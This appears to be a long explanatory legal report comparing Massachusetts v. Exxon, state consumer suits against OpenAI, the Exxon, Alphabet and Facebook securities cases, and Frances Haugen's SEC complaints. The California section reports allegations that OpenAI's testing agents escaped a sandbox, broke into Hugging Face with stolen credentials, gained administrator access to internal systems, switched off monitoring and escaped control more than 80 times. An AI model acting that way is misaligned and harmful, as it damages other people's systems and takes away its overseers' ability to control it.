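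Healey filed a 211-page complaint on 24 October 2019, two days after the New York trial opened. Like New York, Massachusetts brought investor claims over Exxon's proxy cost of carbon, but it also accused the company of hiding from investors the wider risk that climate change posed to its business and the economy. In its consumer claims, Massachusetts alleged that Exxon had marketed fuel and motor oil as good for the environment without mentioning their contribution to global warming, and had run advertising campaigns that exaggerated its work on clean energy. The Intercept (2019) traced the company's newspaper advertising back to weekly essay-style advertisements in the New York Times, with titles such as "Reset the alarm".

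Exxon moved the case to federal court a month later. In its notice, ExxonMobil (2019) pointed out that New York had just dropped its two fraud counts, and called this a concession that the state had no evidence of intent or reliance. This argument had little force in Massachusetts, where the attorney general does not have to prove either one. The later New York judgment does not bind Massachusetts, which was not a party to that case, but a judge there could still find its reasoning about carbon prices persuasive.

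In March 2020 a federal judge sent the case back to state court, and his written opinion in May found that the complaint raised only state-law claims, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. Exxon then tried the state's anti-SLAPP ("strategic litigation against public participation") law, which lets defendants quickly end lawsuits brought to punish them for petitioning the government. Exxon said that it had made the disputed statements to influence energy policy, and that Massachusetts was trying to force it to advocate the state's own views on climate change.

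The trial court refused to dismiss the suit in 2021, although it recognised that some of the statements were petitioning. On 24 May 2022 the state's highest court held that the anti-SLAPP law does not apply to enforcement actions by the attorney general. Exxon therefore cannot use that law to have the case dismissed early. The court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects the statements as free speech, and Exxon can still argue that it does.

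Exxon's federal suit against the investigators ended in 2022, when the appeals court rejected its appeal. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office has since argued that this litigation bars Exxon from claiming in the state case that Massachusetts singled it out.

Much of the dispute in 2026 has been over documents. In February, Exxon asked the court for a protective order limiting what it had to give the state, and both sides filed further arguments on such an order in April. Exxon was also seeking documents from Massachusetts, which it had sued in 2025 over a public records request about whether the state had followed its own climate law. Bloomberg Law's *Exxon, Massachusetts Clash Over Climate Damages, Public Records* (2026) reported that Exxon amended this suit on 19 May to allege a violation of its equal protection rights. The two sides were in court again the next day, and were also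 disputing climate damages that week.

In July a judge rejected Exxon's attempt to revive constitutional claims in the records suit, which he called "over-litigated" (Manganis, 2026, *Judge Blocks Exxon's Due Process Claims In Records Suit*). A month later state environmental regulators asked for two more weeks to search for records that one of Exxon's lawyers wanted (Manganis, 2026, *Mass. Eyes More Time For 'Greenwash' Records Response*).

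In autumn 2026, more than ten years after Healey's first demand, the deception case was still before the trial court and the parties were exchanging evidence. No court has decided whether Exxon deceived anyone in Massachusetts.

The U.S. Supreme Court could also affect the case. In early October it heard *Suncor v. Boulder*, which could determine whether oil companies must face state lawsuits over climate damage and misleading the public, according to Common Dreams' *Alito Recusal in Landmark Climate Case Called 'Bare Minimum'*. A ruling for the companies would probably hurt Massachusetts less than Boulder, a Colorado community seeking compensation for the effects of warming. Massachusetts is suing over what Exxon told people in the state, and the federal judge in 2020 thought those allegations had little to do with uniquely federal interests. A broad ruling for the companies would still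 give Exxon another ground for delay.

### What the documents show so far

The case has already produced material that the New York trial did not. In April 2026 Massachusetts filed a deposition and internal documents to show why it needed to search further. Truthout's *New Documents Expose Exxon’s Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence*, a commentary hostile to Exxon, quotes them. Joseph Weissman, a scientist in the company's former algae biofuel programme, testified about a press release that presented algae as a climate solution Exxon would soon produce at scale. He called its claims "patently false" and said he had told the company so. In an internal memo, the stated aim was to make consumers believe that Exxon "is committed to helping solve climate change".

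Another document, a 1992 paper on Exxon's operations in the Beaufort Sea north of Canada and Alaska, predicted that thinner ice could make offshore drilling easier and cheaper. The Los Angeles Times had reported similar Arctic research in 2015, so the paper only adds detail. Weissman's testimony seems more important because it concerns recent advertising and a particular statement. If Massachusetts can show who received his objection, the testimony could establish that the company knew of the problem. Neither Exxon's lawyers nor a judge has yet tested the testimony at trial.

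The documents became public because Exxon wanted to limit discovery and the state had to show the judge what it had already found. In October, *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reported that the state's court filings revealed new details of the company's internal deliberations. A settlement could keep the remaining documents private permanently.

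Connecticut brought a narrower case. Its attorney general, William Tong, sued Exxon in September 2020 under the state's unfair trade practices act and made no investor claims. This avoided any dispute over share prices or the two carbon figures, but it also gave up the more specific statements that Exxon had made to shareholders. The case was held up in federal court until September 2023, when an appeals court sent it back to the state courts. Tong also asked for an order requiring Exxon to disclose its climate research, which would bear directly on what the company knows.

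Consumer law does not solve New York's problem of proving that the truth would have mattered. New York City sued Exxon and other oil companies under its own consumer protection law in 2021, and a judge dismissed the case in January 2025. The city had said that its residents cared about the climate and that the companies had misled them about fossil fuels. The judge thought these claims conflicted, because residents who cared so much would already know that petrol causes warming. A company has an easier defence when the danger is common knowledge than when its own tests found something outsiders had no way to know.

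### Florida and the computing power for safety

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Florida's complaint (2026) makes ten claims. Four are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others include negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Act allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida mainly alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while knowing that it could give dangerous advice.

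In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Florida, which dates the pledge to 2022, alleges that Altman promised the team 20 percent of the company's computing power but that it received 1 to 2 percent, mostly on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing of its GPT-4o model from months to one week to launch a day before Google released a rival, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

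These are allegations, and Florida's evidence for the computing-power claim is secondhand. The complaint cites an April 2026 New Yorker article whose reporters interviewed more than a hundred people. For other claims about OpenAI's internal affairs, it cites press reports, statements by former employees, and evidence from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Nothing in the complaint's footnotes suggests that Florida had obtained OpenAI's records with a subpoena before suing.

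Whether OpenAI broke the promise also depends on what it promised. Its 2023 announcement offered 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. This could mean that the team would get 5 percent of the 2023 total each year. If OpenAI's capacity then tripled, that share would be less than 2 percent of the new total. It could also mean that the team would have a fifth of the 2023 machines for all four years, in which case 1 to 2 percent looks like a serious breach. OpenAI's own records of computer use would largely settle this, and Florida could demand them in discovery.

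Even if the promise was broken, that might not be consumer deception. Florida defines a deceptive practice as one likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. Someone choosing a chatbot to plan meals probably does not consider how many chips a research team has. The false statements that Florida lists under its deception claim concern ChatGPT's safety, abilities and testing, and do not include the promise. The state uses the broken promise to argue that Altman did not take danger seriously. An investor worried about the company's long-term prospects might have better reason to call the promise material.

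OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuits over ChatGPT in October, saying that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In that summary, the company did not address the claim about computing power. Florida's civil case has not reached trial. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a separate criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University.

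### Texas follows Florida

Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, sued OpenAI and Altman in October 2026 under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) reports that Paxton had already used the act well beyond ordinary consumer disputes, against companies such as Roblox and TikTok. The act's list of deceptive practices includes withholding known information about a product in order to win a sale that the buyer would otherwise have refused.

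That provision requires intent, so a violation would be harder to prove than ordinary misleading advertising. But a company could not avoid liability simply by saying nothing about its tests.

Paxton alleges that OpenAI abandoned its non-profit mission, rushed ChatGPT to market and did not disclose the risks. The passages Asianet Newsable quotes match Florida's complaint almost word for word, with "Texas" in place of "Florida", so the second lawsuit puts more pressure on OpenAI but should not count as independent confirmation of the facts. OpenAI's October statement applied to the state suits over ChatGPT generally. The Texas case, only weeks old, was also pending in mid-November, when the Associated Press counted at least eight such suits.

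### California and the attack on Hugging Face

California's lawsuit is less about what consumers bought. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw.

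Other states began questioning OpenAI in August, when a coalition of attorneys general wrote to the company that its failure to ensure the safety of its products posed an imminent risk to their states, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) then announced a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also served one in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

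Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, making two claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes both.

- Under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, he alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems. Penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.
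- He also calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. He argues that the danger to businesses and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight, and that it ignored earlier signs that agents had been escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The assurance is a specific statement about the company's internal practice that investigators could compare with its logs, so it is a much better basis for a deception claim than a general commitment to safety.

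The most striking new fact in the complaint is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has spoken of "80 known incidents", but these are the company's own reports of lost control and should not be read as 80 separate hacks. California also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta says the full extent is unknown because the company has not answered detailed questions from his office.

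OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on any of California's claims.

Pusateri's point about publication deserves some weight. Much of Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, including its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. Companies may decide to publish less as a result. California's claims weaken that incentive, though, because a practice can be unfair, or a nuisance, even if the company said nothing about it.

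### Public warnings and private knowledge

Unlike Exxon's executives, AI executives have often said in public that their technology could be catastrophic. Florida quotes Altman's remarks about AI ending the world as evidence that he knew of the danger, and California notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI could answer that it did not hide these dangers, because it warned the public about them.

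That answer would probably work against a claim that OpenAI concealed the risks of AI in general, but less well against a claim that it concealed its own failures. A company that warns that AI agents might one day attack computer systems has not disclosed that its own agents have already escaped from its tests. States are therefore likely to do better with narrow claims that contrast a particular assurance with a particular internal record, but those are also the claims for which they most need documents they do not yet have.

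Nuisance law also makes a company's private knowledge important. California counties sued paint manufacturers in 2000 over lead in old houses. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a judgment against three of them, because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing it was harmful. The counties did not have to prove that any homeowner relied on an advertisement, and the companies' historical records were central to the case. But courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. California would be extending nuisance law to software tests, and its courts, though friendlier to such claims, have not decided a case like this one.

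The lead paint case lasted nineteen years, until a settlement in 2019. Massachusetts has pursued Exxon for more than ten years without reaching a trial. AI companies may replace several generations of models in that time, so a court's findings about a 2026 test could arrive long after the system is out of use. The early stages of a case therefore matter more for anyone who wants timely information. California disclosed the figure of more than 80 incidents about four months after the attack, and unlike investors in a federal securities case, it did not have to survive a motion to dismiss first.

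A state can also make publication of a company's documents part of a settlement. Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in 1994, largely under consumer protection and antitrust law, and settled during the trial in 1998. The settlement required the companies to keep tens of millions of pages of internal documents in a depository open to the public. Researchers have used them ever since to study what the industry knew about smoking. Florida's complaint asks the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting its risks or failing to warn of them, and to award damages and penalties. It does not ask for publication of the company's safety tests.

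## When do investors win suits over risks a company already knew about?

Exxon's shareholders sued over some of the same statements that New York had challenged, and in May 2026 a Dallas jury ruled against them on every claim. Two years earlier, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay its investors $350 million over a software flaw that Google had found and kept quiet. Both groups sued under Rule 10b-5 in securities class actions, in which one or a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought while the price was allegedly distorted.

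### How a class action begins

Most of these suits follow a sudden fall in a company's share price. Law firms look for earlier statements that the bad news seems to contradict, and one of them files a complaint for a shareholder, often within days. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 then requires a public notice so that other investors can ask to lead the case. The judge normally picks the applicant with the largest loss, often a pension fund. Congress hoped large investors would control the lawyers.

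In the Exxon case, Pedro Ramirez Jr. filed the complaint in November 2016, and a Pennsylvania carpenters' pension fund took over as lead plaintiff. The fund's representative spent at least sixty hours on the case. But in his deposition he could not say whether it had anything to do with climate change, and he could name no defendant except Exxon, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023). Judge Ed Kinkeade accepted him anyway, because the law lets such representatives rely on their lawyers.

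### Suing without the documents

The company usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the suit. In deciding whether to do so, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, but the complaint must meet a higher standard under the 1995 act than in an ordinary civil case. Investors must identify each misleading statement and explain why it was misleading. The facts must also support a strong inference of intent or recklessness, which the Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

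Congress imposed the act's freeze on discovery because it believed some lawyers were filing weak suits, knowing that companies would rather settle than search millions of emails. Before ruling on the motion to dismiss, a judge can lift the freeze only if the investors need particular discovery to preserve evidence or to avoid unfair harm to their case. A Texas magistrate judge held in May 2026 that the freeze did not apply during a later kind of motion, in a case that was not a class action, according to A&O Shearman's *Fifth Circuit Securities Litigation Quarterly* (2026). But the freeze can last for years. Facebook's investors first sued in 2018, and their judge was still refusing to lift it in 2025.

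Investors therefore have to learn about the company's internal affairs from someone else, such as a former employee, a journalist or a government investigator. Exxon's investors had unusual help from John Oleske, a lawyer in the New York attorney general's office, who filed a court statement in June 2017 describing what the state had found out about Exxon's internal carbon prices. The investors took most of their allegations about those prices from his statement. Kinkeade largely refused to dismiss their suit in August 2018. After Exxon won in New York, it argued that the Texas suit depended on the same failed theory, but Kinkeade declined to reconsider (Dorothy Atkins, 2022, *Exxon's NY Climate Trial Win Can't Doom Texas Securities Suit*).

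### What the share price has to show

Next, the investors ask the judge to certify the class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position. Thousands of shareholders cannot each testify about what they read, so the class depends on the presumption that the market price reflects the company's public statements.

Since 2014 companies have been able to defeat that presumption at this stage by showing that the statement did not affect the price. As in the New York trial, experts on both sides look mainly at the day the truth came out. If the price did not fall, the statement probably had not kept it high.

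At trial the investors also have to prove loss causation, and under *Dura* it isn't enough that they paid too much.

### What a shareholder could recover

Suppose Northmere, the invented company whose bill-paying agent failed 31 of 200 security tests, has listed its shares. Northmere writes in its annual report that attackers "may" be able to manipulate the agent. A newspaper then publishes the test results, and the share price drops from $50 to $40. Shares of similar companies fall 4 percent that day, which would explain $2 of the drop, so the investors' expert attributes the other $8 to the news.

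An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $50 after the report and still holds them has a claim for $8,000. One who bought after the report and sold the day before the article has no claim, because she sold at the same inflated price she had paid. Anyone who bought before the report has no claim based on it either.

The 1995 act then caps each loss at the difference between what the investor paid and the average price over the 90 days after the truth emerged, because Congress thought markets often overreact to bad news. If Northmere's shares average $45 over that period, the claim falls from $8,000 to $5,000.

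If 60 million shares qualify on the same terms, the class lost $300 million. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Securities Fraud Jury Verdicts Test High-Stakes Strategy* (2026) reports that investors often recover single-digit percentages in settlements. A settlement for 5 percent of that loss would be $15 million. If the lawyers take a quarter, $11.25 million is left, or about 19 cents a share, and the investor with the $5,000 claim receives $187.50.

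Insurers often pay much of a settlement and the company pays most of the rest, so executives rarely bear the cost themselves. When the company pays, its current shareholders in effect compensate its former ones. Critics have long argued that this makes class actions a weak deterrent. They seem right about the financial threat, but executives may worry more about having their own emails read aloud in court.

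### Protection for forecasts

The 1995 act also protects companies that make predictions. Investors cannot win damages over a prediction if the company labelled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the prediction was false.

If Northmere predicts that sales will double next year and warns that security problems in its agent could prevent this, the safe harbour probably covers the prediction. The safe harbour does not cover statements about the present or the past, such as "our agent passed its tests". It also does not cover financial statements prepared under accounting rules, or statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

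### How the cases end

The economic consultancy NERA counted roughly 120 dismissals and 90 settlements in 2024. The median settlement that year was about $14 million. Trials are rare. The D&O Diary's *Rare Securities Suit Trial Results in Defense Verdict in ExxonMobil Case* (2026) reports about 30 trials out of more than 7,000 suits since 1996. Bloomberg Law counted fewer than 30 in about 7,500 suits. About 22 of the trials Bloomberg Law counted reached a verdict, and investors won at least part of their claim in about two-thirds of those.

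That success rate is a poor guide to the average case, because both sides settle most of the claims whose outcome they can predict. Companies also settle because they fear the potential damages. In 2026 there were three verdicts in three months. A jury in March held Elon Musk liable to Twitter investors over two social media posts, with damages that could exceed $2 billion. In April a jury cleared a hedge fund that had sold its stake in the vaccine developer Vaxart. Exxon's verdict came on 14 May.

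### Ramirez v. Exxon

The investors originally claimed that Exxon had misled them about its use of a proxy cost of carbon, the oil reserves at Kearl in Alberta, and the value of its natural gas fields in the Rocky Mountains. The proxy cost connected the three claims, because the investors argued that Exxon would have admitted the losses at Kearl and in the Rockies much sooner if it had applied the cost it published.

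In August 2023 Kinkeade examined seven dates on which the investors said some of the truth had come out. Exxon had hired Allen Ferrell, its expert from the New York trial, to show that none of the news had moved the share price.

Kinkeade agreed with Ferrell on the dates that directly concerned climate. One was in November 2015, when the Guardian reported that New York was investigating Exxon. Ferrell checked 480 analysts' reports from the period. Six commented on the investigation, and none of those six analysts lowered a price target because of it. Another was in January 2016, when the Los Angeles Times published an article that preceded the one clearly significant price fall in New York's case. The fall was significant when measured from one day's close to the next, but not from the close to the next morning's opening price. Kinkeade thought the shorter period was probably better suited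 to a brief article published hours before trading began, and he noted that no analyst had mentioned the article.

The investors also argued that if Exxon had used its published carbon price, it would have recognised losses earlier, so its later announcements of possible losses also corrected its statements about carbon. Kinkeade was not persuaded, because those announcements did not mention the proxy cost and there was almost no evidence that the market had made the connection. He refused to certify a class for the carbon claims, without deciding whether Exxon's statements about carbon were true. Few shareholders had lost enough to sue alone, so the refusal effectively ended the climate part of the case more than two years before trial.

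Only one date survived, 28 October 2016. Exxon announced that day that it might have to remove 3.6 billion barrels of oil sands, and another billion barrels elsewhere in North America, from its proved reserves. Proved reserves are the quantities that a company can extract profitably at current costs and the average prices of the previous twelve months. Analysts were surprised, and the shares fell by more than chance could explain. The class shrank to people who had bought shares between 24 February 2016, when Exxon filed its annual report for 2015, and the October announcement.

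The trial began on 28 April 2026 with about $3 billion at stake. According to A&O Shearman, the jury had to decide whether Exxon and three former executives, including Rex Tillerson, had committed fraud through three statements in the annual report:

- the size of the proved reserves at Kearl;
- the average prices and production costs there;
- the conclusion that the Rocky Mountain gas fields had not lost enough value to require a write-down.

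None of them was about climate. The D&O Diary observed that climate had received little attention at trial, though it was a prominent theme in the original complaint.

The investors' case against Exxon was about falling oil prices. The benchmark price of heavy Canadian crude dropped 83 percent between June 2014 and January 2016, and Exxon's competitors wrote down billions of dollars of assets while Exxon did not. The investors alleged that the Canadian operations had been losing money since at least mid-November 2015. Exxon's report implied an average profit of $5.87 a barrel for the year. The investors did not claim that this average was wrong, only that it hid the losses in the last few weeks. They told the jury that Exxon had done this to get a better interest rate on a bond offering (Law360's *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corporation et al*). The complaint had alleged the same motive and put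 the debt sale at $12 billion, according to Law360 (2018).

Exxon's report had also warned that if prices stayed low, some Canadian reserves "could temporarily not qualify" as proved. The investors argued that this was far too mild because the reserves' removal was "all but certain" by February 2016. But the reserves had not yet been removed. Proved reserves depend on a twelve-month average price, and even on the investors' account, the Kearl reserves were at most close to failing the test at the end of 2015. Exxon could fairly describe its warning as a good-faith prediction about prices nobody controlled.

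Exxon's lawyers focused on intent. Lead trial lawyer Tom Melsheimer said that the investors had no emails or other documents showing that anyone had falsified a number (Shrake (2026), in *Dallas Jury Clears ExxonMobil in Securities Fraud Case*). Employees testified that they had followed the rules, and Tillerson testified that he had never pressed them to make the figures look better. Todd (2026) reported in *Three Firms. One Trial Team. $3 Billion on the Line* that Melsheimer used the word "hindsight" almost twenty times in his closing speech. Dan Toal, another Exxon lawyer, doubted that the jurors had mastered the reserves test but thought they had believed the witnesses.

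The jury took less than four hours to find for every defendant on every statement, according to Paul, Weiss' *ExxonMobil Wins Complete Defense Verdict in Rare Securities Class Action Jury Trial* (2026). King & Spalding's *K&S Obtains Complete Defense Verdict on Behalf of Exxon* (2026) reports that the court then denied the investors a new trial. It isn't clear which element mattered most to the jurors. Bloomberg Law's *ExxonMobil Wins at Securities Trial Over Downturn Accounting* (2026) described the investors as failing to prove misrepresentations, while the winning lawyers credit their evidence about intent.

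### When "could" describes something that has already happened

A warning about a risk can itself mislead. If a company says hackers could steal its customers' data, a reader may reasonably assume that the company doesn't know of any theft. If it does know of one, the warning is arguably a half-truth. This matters after *Macquarie* because a risk-factor section gives investors dozens of statements to challenge.

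*In re Alphabet* is probably the clearest example. In spring 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had for about three years let outside developers see profile information that users had marked as private. The bug affected as many as 500,000 accounts. Legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators and draw comparisons with Facebook, then in the middle of its Cambridge Analytica scandal. Google fixed the bug without announcing it. In April and July Alphabet filed quarterly reports stating that its risk factors, which included a general warning about data breaches, had not materially changed.

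The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug and the memo that October. Alphabet's shares fell about 2 percent over two days, and much further on the third, when the whole stock market dropped. A federal judge dismissed the investors' suit in 2020. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived the claims about the two quarterly reports. Alphabet argued that it had repaired the bug before filing them. The court replied that Google's business depended on users' trust, which news of the bug could damage even after the repair. The court also upheld the dismissal of claims over ten vaguer statements about privacy, which it considered puffery. Alphabet settled in February 2024 without admitting wrongdoing.

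*In re Facebook* arose from a personality quiz app made by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also collected information about their friends. Kogan sold data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that built profiles of American voters. The Guardian reported this in December 2015, and Facebook asked Kogan and the firm to delete the data. Facebook's annual report for 2016 described misuse of users' data as something that could happen.

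In March 2018 the New York Times and the Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica had not deleted the data. Facebook's shares fell nearly 7 percent on the next trading day and another 2.5 percent the day after. In July, after the company reported slower growth, the shares fell almost 19 percent in a day.

The trial judge, Edward Davila, dismissed the investors' complaint three times. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived most of it. The court held that the warning could be misleading even if Facebook did not yet know how much harm the misuse would do to its business. It also revived claims over promises that users controlled their own data. But it upheld the dismissal of claims about a spokesman's 2017 statement that Facebook's investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing. Of the three kinds of statement, that one looks the most plainly false, but the investors had not alleged enough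 to show intent to deceive.

Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that a risk factor warns about the future and that nobody reads one as a promise that the event has never happened. By its reasoning, a company that warns of fires does not need to list every past fire, and requiring it to do so would fill annual reports with old incidents that no longer matter. A dissenting Ninth Circuit judge had made a similar point. Facebook also noted that the Guardian had published the story more than a year before the annual report.

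The investors answered that wording matters. A company that has just had a fire may say so, or say nothing about fires, but it should not write as if a fire were only a possibility. I find this argument more convincing when the past event still threatens the business, as the Cambridge Analytica misuse did, than when the company has fully dealt with it.

The justices heard the case in November 2024 and dismissed it later that month without deciding the question. The Ninth Circuit's rule therefore still applies in California, where most of the large AI developers are based. Other federal appeals courts have been more favorable to companies. The First Circuit, in Boston, asked in a 2021 case whether the company had known that the bad event was nearly certain. The Sixth Circuit, in Ohio, suggested in 2015 that a warning about the future is not a statement about the present.

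The Facebook case then went back to Davila, who let part of it continue (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). The questions left for him included how much the executives had intended (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Stuck With Part of Investors' Cambridge Analytica Lawsuit*, 2026). In August 2026 the investors asked him to certify a class of everyone who bought shares between February 2017 and July 2018 (MLex, *Investors seek class certification in US Facebook securities litigation*, 2026). Facebook, now called Meta, can dispute the effect on the share price at that stage, as Exxon did.

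The SEC finished much sooner. In July 2019, sixteen months after the scandal broke, Facebook agreed to pay the agency $100 million over the same warnings. The SEC alleged that the company had presented misuse of data as hypothetical for more than two years after learning that it had occurred, which Facebook neither admitted nor denied. The agency chose charges that require only negligence, so it avoided the question of intent, which the investors have been litigating for eight years. It has used the same theory since, including in 2024, when the technology company Unisys paid $4 million to settle charges that it had described cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions.

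### What the stronger cases had in common

| | Internal record | Public statement | Price when the news came out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon, carbon claims | Lower carbon costs in planning models | Reports describing a higher proxy cost | No fall that the judge linked to carbon costs | No class certified, 2023 |
| Exxon, reserves claims | Alleged losses at Kearl from late 2015 | Annual figures, and a warning that reserves could later fail the test | Significant fall, October 2016 | Jury verdict for Exxon, 2026 |
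| Alphabet | Memo on the Google+ bug, spring 2018 | No material change in risk factors | Fell for three days, partly with the market | $350 million settlement, 2024 |
| Facebook, investors | Staff knew of the misuse from 2015 | Misuse "could" happen | Fell nearly 7 percent, then almost 19 percent in July | Partly past dismissal, undecided |
| Facebook, SEC | The same | The same | Not needed | $100 million settlement, 2019 |

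Alphabet's investors had a document that stated the problem, came from a known group of people and predated the public filing. Judges could compare the document with the filing without software expertise. Exxon's investors also had evidence of losses, but they had to convince the jury that an accurate yearly average and a cautious warning were fraudulent, which required the jury to assess accounting judgments and oil prices. A company can defend a judgment by showing that competent people made it honestly, but it has more trouble defending a statement that an event might happen when its own staff have written that it already has.

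The dates of a company's records matter as much as their contents. Facebook's spokesman may have been wrong in 2017, but the investors could not show that the people responsible for his statement knew it was wrong. Exxon's reserves became unprofitable under the SEC's test only later in 2016, so their removal proved little about what its executives believed in February. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Wins Complete Defense Jury Verdict for ExxonMobil* (2026) makes this point about the later write-downs.

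Private investors need a price fall to recover money, but they can be paid even when the fall has other causes. Alphabet's worst day was also a bad day for the whole market, so it would have had a good argument that the bug caused only a small part of the loss. It still settled for $350 million, which shows that avoiding the claim was worth that much to the company, but not that the investors would have won. With only a few cases to compare, it is hard to say which of these factors matters most.

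### What the public learned

The suits revealed less than one might expect from the documents behind them. In Alphabet's case, the Wall Street Journal had obtained the most important document before anyone sued. Investors became entitled to discovery after the appeals, but they settled before the evidence could be presented at trial.

The Exxon jury saw hundreds of exhibits and heard Tillerson testify in public, but nearly all of this evidence concerned reserves and accounting. The New York trial revealed far more about how Exxon planned for climate rules.

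The cases against Facebook have brought out more information. The SEC's 2019 complaint disclosed that employees had asked for an investigation of Cambridge Analytica in September 2015 and had called it "sketchy". The investors' *Fourth Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2025), which draws on facts they learned through discovery, alleges that Facebook first rejected Kogan's app for requesting data it did not need, then overrode that decision.

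A separate suit in Delaware accused Meta's directors of failing to prevent the privacy violations. It reached trial in July 2025 and settled for $190 million after one day of testimony, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify but did not.

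## What did Frances Haugen's complaints to the SEC achieve?

Frances Haugen took her evidence about Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, to the SEC as well as to the press. She joined the company as a product manager in 2019 and worked first on political misinformation, then on counter-espionage. By the time she left in May 2021, she had copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Her lawyers used them in a series of complaints alleging that Facebook had misled its investors about teenage mental health, hate speech and much else.

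### Why a financial regulator

No federal agency was responsible for what social networks do to teenagers' mental health or to politics. The Federal Trade Commission could punish deceptive business practices and enforce a children's privacy law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected platforms from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and the First Amendment protected much of the content itself. Haugen told senators that regulators could see some of Facebook's problems but not their causes, because they had no access to its data (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Kids Online*, 2023).

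Haugen's lawyer was John Tye, a former State Department whistleblower who founded the non-profit Whistleblower Aid. In The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), he recalled that his first advice was to file with the SEC. Haugen hesitated because she did not want to be the company's adversary. Tye told her that filing would legally protect her from retaliation, and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to act on her evidence. The SEC can also pay whistleblowers, though he did not give that as a reason.

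### How the whistleblower programme works

A whistleblower submits a form called a TCR, for "tip, complaint or referral", and can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer. At least one other whistleblower used this route against Facebook before Haugen. In June 2020, lawyers for an anonymous person sent the SEC their fourth supplement in that case, in a letter that the National Whistleblower Center (2020) published. They asked the agency to keep the supplement confidential but did not object if it shared the information with other law enforcement bodies. The SEC can pass tips to the Justice Department and to state attorneys general.

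The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC actually collects. For a penalty the size of Facebook's $100 million settlement in 2019, that would be $10 million to $30 million. Officials consider how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped afterwards. They can pay more to someone who first used the company's internal reporting system, and less to someone who delayed or took part in the misconduct. When the maximum award would be $5 million or less, they normally pay the full 30 percent. One person who substantially helped an investigation received nothing because the agency had not collected any money by the time of its decision, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

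The figures below come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

| Fiscal year, ending 30 September | Tips | Awards | Enforcement actions filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

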